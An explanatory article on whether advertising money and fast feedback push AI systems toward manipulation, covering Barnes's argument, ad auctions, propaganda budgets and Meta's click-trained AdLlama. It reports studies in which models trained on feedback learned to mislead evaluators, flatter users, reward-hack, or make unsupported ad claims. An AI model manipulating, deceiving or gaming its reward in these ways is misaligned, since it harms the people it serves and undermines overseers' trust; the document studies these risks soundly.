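# Economic incentives for AI persuasion and manipulation: advertising, propaganda and short-term feedback

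## The argument that money and fast feedback favour manipulative AI

Companies, political campaigns and governments pay to change what people buy, believe and do, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for this work. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write advertisements, recommend products and keep people company for hours at a time. Developers can tune these systems on quick signs of success, such as clicks, good ratings and return visits the next day. The worry is that the money and the fast feedback together push AI away from honest persuasion and towards manipulation. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded METR, a group that tests advanced models, set out an early version of this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She was far from sure that it was right.

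### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly defined, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. A car dealer persuades a family fairly if he shows them the crash-test results for a safer model, but manipulates them if he falsely claims that another buyer is on the way. He may sell the same car at the same price either way, so nobody could tell from his sales figures which method he used.

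Most real cases are less clear than the dealer's lie. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by LLMs, give the example of someone who picks only the facts that help his case, and they suspect that no clear line separates fair persuasion from unfair. Philosophers have not found one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all three face awkward cases. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would exclude nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually notices, while counting every appeal to something other than reason would include graphic warnings about smoking. It is also unclear whether a surgeon who wants a patient to have an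 operation manipulates them by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Philosophers disagree about advertising too. Some hold that ads which convey no information tamper with people's desires, while others answer that the critics vastly overrate what ads can do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, says that the distinction is contentious in practice and that measures against manipulation will therefore probably also hinder useful teaching, emotional support and commerce.

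### From paying customers to unintended manipulation

Barnes first argues that a more persuasive AI system would have ready customers, because advertisers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on persuasion and propagandists spend tens of billions, by her estimates. Other industries would build some of the parts anyway. Entertainment companies, for instance, have their own reasons to pay for attractive, realistic characters that can hold a conversation.

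Persuasion also suits machine learning, which works well when there are many attempts to learn from, each with a score. Barnes calculated that a developer with $100m to spend at $20 an hour could pay for 30 million ten-minute chats between people and a model, each followed by a question about what the person now thinks. She also guessed that much of persuasion is standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and sounding like one of the listener's own group, all of which a model can learn from human writing.

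Training a model to explain things correctly is harder, because only someone who knows the subject can confirm that an explanation is right, whereas anyone can report being convinced. Expert feedback is also slow and expensive. (A commenter on the post added that the gap is widest in philosophy, where nobody knows what would make an explanation correct.) Barnes treats this as a special case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend when they can reward only what they can measure.

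Manipulation could also arise without advertisers or propagandists, when a company that wants satisfied customers trains its assistant on their ratings. In the scenario Barnes treated as central, users give the best ratings to an assistant that argues strongly for what they already think and weakly for the other side, so the assistant learns to do that. Jones and Bergen describe the same problem with paid evaluators, who mean to reward a model for being helpful but may instead reward it for seeming helpful.

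Experimental evidence supports this where people struggle to check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised the rate at which evaluators misjudged a model's programs from 31.3% to 45.7%, though the model had become no better at the task. When the researchers trained against a more accurate reward, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the feedback was the cause.

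A model rewarded for convincing people will not necessarily learn to manipulate them. Training favours whatever scores well, so if honest reasons change more minds than tricks do, the model should learn to give honest reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read about it on static cards. The model had a covert goal, and for some participants it was also told to use manipulative tactics to achieve it. The researchers treat such tactics as a harm in themselves, because they subvert a person's reasoning, and measure their results separately. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or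 behaviour. Barnes's argument therefore looks strongest where the person scoring an answer cannot check it, and weaker where tricks bring no advantage.

### How a model learns from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries outputs and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher. For a chatbot, the scores often come indirectly from people. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Having people judge every answer in training would be too slow, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much raters would like an answer. Its predictions then serve as the scores. If the raters preferred flattering answers, the reward model will tend to score flattery highly.

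Companies use A/B tests to choose between versions of a product. They give each user one of two versions at random, then compare a metric such as the share of each group that still subscribes a month later. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, a large enough difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the product.

The catch is that the metric a company cares about often barely moves. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writing from Netflix, explains that most changes to a subscription service have tiny effects on retention, the share of members who stay, and that only a very large test can detect them. The number of users needed in each group is

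n = 2ω(z + 0.84)² / τ²

where τ is the size of the effect, ω is the variance of the metric from one user to the next, z sets how strict the test is, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of catching a real effect. Because τ enters as a square, an effect one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many users. With the values Chou chose for his simulations, a typical effect on the true goal needs about 20,000 people per group, and a typical effect on a more responsive stand-in needs about 300.

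A proxy metric is an easily measured stand-in for what one really wants. Subscription services use engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, as a proxy for retention. Chou advises firms to weigh both metrics, giving the true goal more weight as tests get larger. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it tends to pick up movements in the long-term goal.

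Delay also makes it harder to work out which action earned the reward, a problem RL researchers call credit assignment. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave a job, and two years later that person is happier. Thousands of other messages, and everything else in the person's life, came between the advice and the happiness. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the challenge as ignoring the irrelevant decisions in between and crediting the ones responsible. A thumbs-up that arrives ten seconds after the advice is easy to link to it. Relying on early signs can be legitimate, though. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) found that when an early sign does predict the late outcome, delay adds to a learner's accumulated error instead of multiplying it.

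For chatbots, the early feedback is usually whether the user liked the reply. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for chatbots tuned to long-term well-being, argues that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Finding out whether a user later regretted a decision takes follow-up, and even then the data are sparse and noisy.

A longer horizon would not be safer by itself, however. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system optimising over many steps has more opportunity to manipulate. A video recommender cannot make anyone addicted with a single suggestion, but it might shift a person's habits over hundreds of them. A developer who optimises for next month's total viewing instead of today's clicks has lengthened the horizon without choosing a better target, and may have given the system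 more chances to manipulate.

### Ordered persuasion and accidental manipulation

Money can lead to manipulative AI in two ways. A buyer may order persuasion, as when a political party hires someone to build a model that wins votes. Or a developer may optimise a product for approval or use, with no wish to deceive anyone, and get manipulation as a by-product. Carroll and colleagues focus on this unintended kind. In their terms, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward it receives in training. A system can have an incentive without ever acting on it, for instance because training stopped before it discovered the behaviour.

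Money and fast feedback can also push people towards manipulative content. Barnes quotes a leaked report, which she thought slightly dubious, on the troll farms behind many large Facebook pages. According to the report, the people running them mostly wanted money and posted whatever drew the most engagement. That tended to be misinformation and divisive posts, so the farms posted more of them over time.

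The remedy depends on whether the manipulation is deliberate or a by-product. An AI company can refuse a customer who orders propaganda, and a government can ban that use. Neither step prevents manipulation that arises as a by-product. To prevent that, the developer would have to change what it measures, and developers have reasons not to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) argues against optimising for user feedback but predicts that financial incentives will keep companies doing it. Many commercial cases will probably fall between the two. Jones and Bergen expect companies to train customer-service agents to increase sales and customer retention. These companies would be asking for persuasion but not deception, though Jones and Bergen warn that the agents could learn deceptive ways to meet those goals.

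### Barnes's doubts, and a reply

Barnes gave many reasons to doubt her own case. Existing persuasion looks weak: political canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Evolution gives a reason to expect this, since ancestors who were easily swayed by strangers would have fared badly. MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, had little success. A large industry also doesn't necessarily produce good research. The drug industry is enormous, yet DeepMind, an AI company, built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Fast feedback has limits too, because what people say straight after a conversation is an imperfect guide to what they believe, and even less of a guide to what they will do next month.

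She thought time might overcome people's resistance. An AI companion isn't limited, as a human persuader is, in the hours it can give each person, and its influence might be closer to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse than to that of a canvasser. She gave three probabilities, which she called "very made-up". She put a 30% chance on such companions becoming feasible, with something like $100m of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She gave the same odds to assistants whose users let them filter the news. She gave 15% to something stronger, an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources even after a warning that it might lie.

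Overall, she rated persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large a threat as standard alignment failure, in which a capable AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and seizes power to achieve them. She added that the two overlap, and that persuasion across society would play a large part in perhaps a quarter of such disasters.

One commenter on Barnes's post thought she had set too high a threshold for danger, and described a less dramatic scenario, without charming AI companions, that might arrive by 2026. In this scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper because one censor with good software can do the work of hundreds, and propaganda made with the latest tools shifts people's views twice as far as it did in 2020. The commenter considered this already really dangerous, because ideologies with access to the tools would spread and become more entrenched at the expense of those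 without it.

The reply avoids most of Barnes's doubts, since doubling a weak effect doesn't require a breakthrough in mind control. But it assumes that propaganda and censorship matter a lot to how ideologies spread, and the commenter wanted research on that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, so cheaper writing may not add much influence. This objection is weaker for censorship and for chatbots that people choose to open.

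## How much is spent on advertising, political campaigns and propaganda

Barnes argued that AI persuasion would have ready customers, citing annual spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on advertising and tens of billions on propaganda. Advertising has since passed $1 trillion a year. Commercial trackers record spending on American political ads down to the individual candidate, but nobody has a reliable total for propaganda. Advertisers, campaigns and propagandists also differ in how soon they learn whether a message worked, which matters about as much to the argument about AI as the size of their budgets.

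### Advertising

Companies will spend about $1.3 trillion on advertising worldwide in 2026, 8.9% more than in 2025, according to the *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) by WPP Media, which buys advertising space for other companies. That is roughly $160 per person, and the largest share of the world economy since 1999. The total covers the advertising revenue of sellers such as search engines, social networks, television stations and billboard owners, but excludes political advertising in the United States.

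A forecast made in June is partly a guess, because much of the year is still to come. AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year* (2026) explains that WPP Media had expected growth of 7.1% the previous December, and raised the number partly because sellers did better than expected in the first quarter.

Recent forecasts of global advertising spending in 2026 differ by as much as some $250 billion. The highest is in WARC's *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026), which puts the total at $1.34 trillion. The lowest is from the advertising group Dentsu, which predicted in December that the market would grow 6.5% in 2026 and reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to Sostav's summary, *Реклама в соцсетях и на маркетплейсах станет главным драйвером мирового рынка* (2026). That implies about $1.09 trillion for 2026.

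Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of advertising. PQ Media's *Global Ad & Marketing Spend to Grow 9.8% in 2026* (2026) counts $832 billion of advertising in 2025, well below WPP Media's figure for that year, but classes another $1.09 trillion as marketing. If a shampoo maker pays an online shop to list its bottles first, one analyst may count the payment as advertising and another as marketing.

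Most advertising spending is digital. WPP Media's *2025 Global End-of-Year Forecast* (2025) puts the digital share for 2026 at 83.7%, which would be nearly $1.1 trillion of the June total. This broad count includes the digital side of television, radio, newspapers and billboards. Dentsu puts the share for 2027 at 71.4%. Barnes used a figure of roughly $400 billion for 2020. By either newer count, digital advertising brings in about $100 million an hour, the amount she imagined for developing persuasive AI.

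Three American companies, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Amazon, collect most of the advertising revenue outside China. WPP Media puts their share at 57.6%, while WARC estimates it at 59.7%, or $659.6 billion, as reported in invidis' *Market Research* (2026). Worldwide, including China, the 25 largest sellers take about three quarters of advertising revenue, and Disney, the biggest owner of traditional media, ranks eleventh among them.

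This concentration weakens Barnes's doubt that a large industry does good research. Much of the money in advertising goes to companies that already build advanced AI, and Alphabet owns DeepMind, the company she compared with the drug industry. According to AdExchanger, all three big sellers are investing heavily in AI, particularly for their advertising products.

Advertising may also pay for much of the AI that consumers use. WPP Media forecasts that advertising beside AI search answers and in chatbots such as ChatGPT will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030. Kate Scott-Dawkins, who presented the forecast for WPP Media, acknowledged that a new kind of advertising has no past data to guide predictions.

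### How an ad auction puts a price on wording

Search engines and social networks sell much of their space by auction, in the moment before a page loads. Suppose two advertisers want the same slot. Advertiser A offers $4 for each click and B offers $2. The platform would earn nothing from an ad that everyone ignored, so it doesn't simply take the higher offer. It also predicts each ad's click-through rate (CTR), which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appears. Say the prediction is 1% for A and 3% for B. The platform multiplies each bid by each rate to work out what one view is worth:

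A: $4 × 0.01 = 4 cents

B: $2 × 0.03 = 6 cents

B wins, though it bid half as much. In a common version of the auction, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. B therefore has to pay the equivalent of A's 4 cents a view, and since only three views in a hundred produce a click, this comes to about $1.33 a click. As a formula,

price per click = b₂p₂ / p₁

where b₂ is the runner-up's bid, p₂ is the runner-up's predicted CTR and p₁ is the winner's.

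Suppose A rewrites its ad and the predicted CTR doubles to 2%. A view of A's ad is now worth 8 cents, so A wins and pays 6 cents divided by 0.02, or $3 a click. With the old wording, A could have won only by bidding more than $6. Better wording also saves money for an advertiser who is already winning. If A had kept its old ad and B had raised its rate from 3% to 4%, B would have kept the slot and its price would have fallen from $1.33 a click to $1.

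The platform also earns more from A's new ad, because A pays $60,000 for a million views and B would have paid $40,000. Platforms therefore have their own reason to help advertisers write ads that people click.

None of this arithmetic depends on why people click. But an advertiser usually wants a conversion, which is an action that follows the click, such as a purchase. Suppose A makes $100 on each sale and one click in 25 leads to a sale, which is why A was willing to pay $4 a click. If the new wording only attracts curious people who buy nothing, clicks double but sales stay the same. One click in 50 now leads to a sale, so each click is worth $2 but costs $3, and A loses $20,000 on a million views. If A tracks its sales, it will notice this, cut its bid to $2 and lose the slot to B again.

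If the new wording instead falsely claims that only two items are left in stock, and shoppers believe it, the extra visitors buy at the old rate. Each click is still worth $4, and A makes $20,000 on the same million views. An honest line that described the product better could have earned as much. The auction therefore puts ads that attract clicks without sales at a disadvantage, at least when advertisers count their sales, but it does not do the same to false claims that sell. Refunds and regret come later, and they lower A's bid only if someone at A connects them with the ad.

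Real auctions are more complicated than this. Platforms reject some ads, set minimum prices and often let advertisers bid for sales instead of clicks. Sales are closer than clicks to what the advertiser wants, but they don't necessarily reflect what is good for the buyer.

Advertising money is moving to places where advertisers can see results quickly. Social media, search and retail media (ads that shops sell on their own sites) make up 66.4% of WARC's total for 2026, and invidis links the growth of retail media to advertisers' wish for measurable performance. A shop that sells both the ad and the product can check whether people who saw the ad then bought the product. WPP Media attributes advertising's unusually large share of the world economy to ads with measured results, in contrast to the speculative brand-building of the dot-com years.

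### Political campaigns

Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, reports that American political advertisers spent just over $12 billion in the two years ending with the November 2026 midterms. The figure comes from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads. It is a record, 8% above the total for the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential election, and about three times the total for the 2018 midterms. It still equals less than 1% of the world's spending on commercial advertising.

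AdImpact's total includes nearly $3.4 billion for Senate campaigns, $2.6 billion for governor's races, $2.4 billion for House of Representatives races and $3 billion for lower offices. Campaigns spent $1.86 billion on advertising in 2025, a record for a year without national contests.

The total leaves out staff, travel and voter outreach, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026). Outlook India's *US Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenSecrets, a research group that follows money in American politics, projected almost the same amount, $11.9 billion, for all campaign spending. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count many ads twice. The Outlook India article also reports that Elon Musk gave about $445 million to Republican candidates and groups, and that OpenSecrets expected more than $1.5 billion to come from donors whose identity is hard to trace.

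Campaigns still spend mainly on television. AdImpact's final count, as given in To Pontiki's *ΜΜΕ ΗΠΑ* (2026), divides the money as follows:

| Medium | Spending, 2025–26 | Change from the 2024 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | $5.85 billion | +9% |
| Streaming television | $2.66 billion | +14% |
| Other digital media | $1.91 billion | +11% |
| Cable television | $1.28 billion | −7% |
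| Radio | $282 million | −13% |
| Satellite television | $83 million | −7% |

Other digital media, including Google and Facebook, received about 16% of the total. Under WPP Media's broad definition of digital, which also counts streaming television, the share is 38%, less than half of digital's share of commercial advertising.

Television has advantages for political campaigns. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps run a project that tracks election ads, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that broadcast viewers tend to be older people, who turn out to vote, and that online targeting cannot reach as many people at once (*Political ads surged in Georgia during the midterms. Here’s who benefited*, 2026). Campaigns also buy television out of habit. Jeff Cosgrove of TargetSmart, a political data company, recalled joking that "nobody gets fired for buying more TV for a political campaign",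 according to TheWrap's *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* (2026).

Campaigns are slowly shifting towards digital advertising. By late October, spending on platforms such as Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X was already 63% higher than in the whole 2022 cycle. Cosgrove said that smaller campaigns were making this shift partly because tight budgets force them to choose which voters to reach. Most of the new digital money, however, seems to have been added to television budgets instead of replacing them.

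Campaigns also get worse feedback than online shops, which can count their sales the same day. A campaign gets its result only on election day, after it has spent the money. Until then it has to rely on polls, donations and clicks as proxies. Clicks on political ads are a particularly poor proxy, because they may come from committed supporters or from opponents who want to argue. Training a model on these clicks would provide much more data about what draws attention than about what changes votes.

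### Propaganda

Barnes gave no source for her figure of tens of billions and said she had seen no estimate that looked reliable. A better estimate is still hard to make. Governments publish some of their media budgets, but these pay for many things that few people would call propaganda and seldom include secret operations.

Russia publishes more about its media spending than most governments do. Its draft budget for 2027 allocates 145.8 billion roubles (about $1.7 billion) to the media, according to Vedomosti's *Правительство планирует снизить госрасходы на СМИ в 2027 году* (2026). RT, the state's international news network, would get 30.7 billion roubles of this (about $360 million). The Moscow Times' *3 миллиарда в неделю* (2026) counts the whole state media budget as propaganda spending and puts it at 146.3 billion roubles in 2026, up from 137.2 billion in 2025.

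However, the total also pays for entertainment channels and for television signals in small towns. One could argue for including the transmitters because they carry the state's version of the news, but they also carry films and cartoons, which are hardly propaganda in the same sense as a report on the war in Ukraine. The digital ministry's plans, as reported in CNews' *Как власти потратят триллион на ИТ, медиа и связь* (2026), include 240.2 billion roubles of media support for 2027 to 2029, or about $950 million a year, and list the cost of transmitting the main digital channels separately. They also allocate 68 billion roubles to systems that control the internet. Those systems limit what Russians can read, which may protect propaganda from competition but is not itself an attempt to persuade.

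China's figures are older and vaguer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports in *China's External Propaganda Activities* (2023) that party leaders want to shape how the outside world sees and deals with China, and that they treat this as a matter of the regime's survival. That aim is broad enough to cover an openly state-owned newspaper, a free trip for foreign journalists or a secret network of fake accounts.

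CNA (2020), an American research organisation, reports that the Chinese Communist Party earmarked $6 billion in 2008 to improve the foreign messaging of six media outlets, after bad publicity before the Beijing Olympics. *Report outlines Beijing's global media manipulation*, an account of research by the analyst Sarah Cook, gives the same amount as an estimate of what China spent on expanding state media in 2009 alone. The two figures may well have a common origin, but the first is money set aside over an unstated period and the second is a single year's spending. Neither source presents $6 billion as China's normal annual budget. Semafor's *Who lost (the information war with) China?* gives a figure roughly ten times smaller, hundreds of millions of dollars a year, spent on broadcast spectrum, African journalists and trips for the world's media, among other things.

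Smaller parts of the Chinese system are easier to follow. DFRLab's *How China funds foreign influence campaigns* (2023) examined the financial reports that party organisations publish, and found that most of the money is public and goes to particular projects, ranging from news programmes and documentaries to feature films. It's unclear how much of a feature film's budget should count as propaganda. For *The Battle at Lake Changjin*, which depicts Chinese soldiers fighting United Nations forces in the Korean War, one could count the whole budget, only the state's contribution, or nothing if people willingly buy tickets.

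Other parts of this spending are secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that Chinese government and party offices probably spend more than $6.6 billion a year on censoring the internet, but it could not find every office's budget. The central internet regulator, the most important office for censorship, publishes no budget, and several police bureaus classify some or all of theirs. Spending on posts written under false names is probably no easier to find. Barnes cites an estimate that paid party workers write about 500 million Chinese social media posts, roughly one in every 200. Their wages could easily be part of an ordinary office's payroll, where no outsider would recognise them as propaganda spending.

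Democracies also pay to influence foreigners, and people disagree about whether to call this propaganda. The United States has long funded stations such as Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts news to audiences in China and neighbouring countries. According to Semafor, the station appears to have lost most of its funding after the government cut foreign broadcasting in 2025. Supporters see such stations as a source of honest news for people whose governments censor it. *One person's think tank, another's propaganda organ*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, takes the opposite view of American efforts in general. It describes a bill in Congress that would provide $325 million a year to support media and civil society groups against China's "malign influence", and calls the result anti-China propaganda. Any estimate of world spending on propaganda would depend heavily on who decided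 whether to count cases like these.

Concealed operations are closer to what most people fear from AI propaganda. In the best-known one, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, spent $1.25 million a month on disinformation during the 2016 American election, according to a figure Barnes took from *Foreign Affairs*. That rate comes to $15 million a year, about 4% of what Russia now plans to give RT. Barnes thought the sum very small and found no evidence of a larger one, but she noted that this did not rule it out.

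Russia's entire media budget, the $6 billion for China and the $325 million a year in the American bill add up to about $8 billion. China's censorship brings the total to nearly $15 billion. This sum mixes different years and purposes and leaves out most of the world's governments, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. Her guess of tens of billions looks quite possible if one counts censorship and everything that state broadcasters show at home. The documented spending on secretly persuading foreigners is far smaller.

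A small budget could make AI more attractive, since a propaganda team with $15 million a year has more to gain from cheap writing than a state television network does. But most of the larger propaganda budgets don't depend on quick results the way advertising budgets do. A state broadcaster can receive government money every year even if it changes no viewer's mind. Barnes's argument relies on plentiful feedback, so it fits online advertising much better than most state propaganda.

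### Spending and effect

Even the $1.3 trillion advertising total is a poor measure of manipulation. It includes supermarkets announcing the price of eggs and plumbers paying to appear when someone searches for help with a burst pipe. Both tell people something they may want to know. It also includes soft-drink companies putting their logos around football pitches, which mostly reminds people of drinks they have tried many times. Forecasters break down their totals by medium, country and industry, but they don't separate false claims from true ones.

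Spending also doesn't measure how much people's behaviour changes, because some advertising only cancels out a rival's. If two car makers both double their advertising budgets, their market shares may not change, and neither may dare to cut back first.

Spending more on ads does not guarantee winning an election. EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads* (2026) reports that Republicans spent $5.51 billion on ads in the 2026 elections and Democrats $5.11 billion, by AdImpact's count, yet Democrats won both the House and the Senate. In Georgia, Rick Jackson's bid for governor accounted for about $203 million of advertising, more than thirteen times the Internet Research Agency's annual budget at its 2016 rate, but he lost.

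Jackson and the Republicans might have done worse without the ads. Parties also spend heavily on the races they most fear losing, which can make heavy spending look less effective than it is. Comparing the winners' budgets with the losers' can't show whether the ads helped, but a randomised test could, and online platforms are unusually well placed to run one.

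## Meta's ad-writing model trained on clicks

Meta ran such a test in early 2024 on AdLlama, an LLM that rewrites advertisers' text for Facebook. Meta had used RL to make the model's ads attract more clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues carried out the training and the test as Meta employees, and describe both in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The case fits Barnes's argument closely, because clicks are plentiful and come quickly, and both Meta and its advertisers can earn more from ads that get more clicks.

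The practice of rewarding an ad-writing model for predicted clicks is older than AdLlama. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces it back to 2019. Meta's contribution was to apply it to an LLM and test the result with tens of thousands of advertisers.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool in the software businesses use to set up Facebook ads. A bookshop owner might type a line inviting people to visit at the weekend. The model suggests other versions, and the owner can choose some, edit them or ignore them all. Facebook accepts up to five versions of the text and favours the ones that perform best.

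Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a simpler model. Its engineers had trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an LLM that Meta makes openly available, to imitate good rewrites of ads. A larger Llama model had produced those examples by following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". For a second imitation model, Meta added rewrites by paid contractors to the training examples. Meta then used this second model as the starting point for AdLlama and as the baseline for judging it.

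To go beyond imitation, the researchers needed to know which wording worked. Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture and target audience. Keeping everything else fixed matters because people respond very differently to ads for restaurants and houses, however good the writing. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 views each. From these they built about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

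They then fitted a reward model to the pairs. It gives each text a score, r, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns two scores into a probability:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scoring to make the recorded winners as likely as possible. The researchers also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

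The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors probably come from chance variation in the clicks. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views gets about 60 clicks, and chance can easily move that number by eight in either direction. The pairs may also be biased, because Meta's testing tool searched for the best text while the ads ran, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached quite the same kinds of people.

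In the final stage, AdLlama practised on about 5.5 million human-written ad texts. It wrote a new version, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted AdLlama to increase the average value of

r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text, y is the new version, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it.

The middle term penalises drifting from the original model. π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two write. It is the average, over texts the new model produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to write each text than the old one. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and about 0.69 if the new model is typically twice as likely as the old one to write the texts it produces. The weight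 β sets how heavily drifting is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could move quickly towards odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

The last term subtracts α for every token (a word or part of a word), because training otherwise tended to make the ads too long.

Jiang and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF). Thousands of Facebook users, rather than a few paid raters, in effect rate each ad by clicking on it or scrolling past.

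Even with the penalties, training reliably raised the scores, but after a certain point the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The likely cause is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model instead of getting better at the task. To choose a version of AdLlama from before the decline, the researchers watched the scores of a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts. A person comparing two ads will easily notice repetition, but would have to check what the shop offers to notice a false promise of free delivery.

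### The 2024 test

For ten weeks from February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

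AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The 6.7% figure adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their industry and past click-through rate. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from better wording. The CTR covers every ad that an advertiser created during the test to prompt an immediate action, even if the advertiser ignored the model's suggestions. AdLlama's effect on the ads that used its text may therefore have been larger than 6.7%. But advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8), while creating no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better.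 Extra variations also give Facebook more versions to choose from, which could raise the CTR even if the texts themselves were no better.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads were true, whether sales rose or whether buyers were later satisfied. The factors they recommend considering in future versions include creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness.

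Earlier research gives a reason to check AdLlama's ads for false claims. According to Murakami and colleagues, a 2021 experiment used RL to make ad text more attractive, with a reward that discouraged phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" where the facts didn't support them. When the researchers removed that part of the reward, the share of ads with unsupported claims rose significantly. AdLlama's objective has no term for truth, though its penalty for drifting may prevent some made-up claims. A bookshop that charges for delivery also has good reason to reject an ad that says delivery is free, but a dishonest advertiser has less reason to reject it, and a busy one may not notice the error.

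None of this shows that AdLlama made false claims more often than the imitation model. Clearer or livelier writing could explain the whole increase in clicks. Comparing a sample of the ads with the advertisers' products and terms would have been a fairly easy way to check for false claims.

### Why Meta used clicks instead of purchases

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier than the click rate.

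The sample-size formula that Chou gives for A/B tests shows how much this matters. At the usual level of strictness, z is 1.96, so 2(z + 0.84)² comes to about 16. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). A relative lift of r changes the rate by rp. Each arm of the test, meaning each group that sees one version, therefore needs about

n = 16(1 − p) / (p r²)

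views. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of views lead to a click, 0.02% lead to a purchase, and a new text raises both rates by 5%. Detecting the extra clicks takes about 630,000 views per arm. Detecting the extra purchases takes about 32 million, or fifty times as many. Real tests would need more still, because the formula treats every view as independent and the same person often sees an ad several times.

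The problem would be worse for AdLlama's reward model, which learns from individual pairs of texts. At the same illustrative rates, a text with 2,000 views would get 20 clicks but only 0.4 purchases on average. About half of the pairs would tie on purchases, and most of the rest would differ by a single sale.

Even good data on purchases may not show whether advertising is profitable. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) studies 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer's gross profit is half of the sale price, it needs an extra 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return. People spent $7 on average during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, because most purchases are infrequent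 and large.

For amounts of money, the rule of 16 becomes 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. Telling this profitable campaign apart from one that had no effect takes 16 × (75 / 0.35)², or about 735,000 people in each group. Telling it apart from a campaign that merely broke even takes about 18 million, because the difference is only 7 cents. In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer whose ads seemed to earn 25% might have lost 25% or earned 75%.

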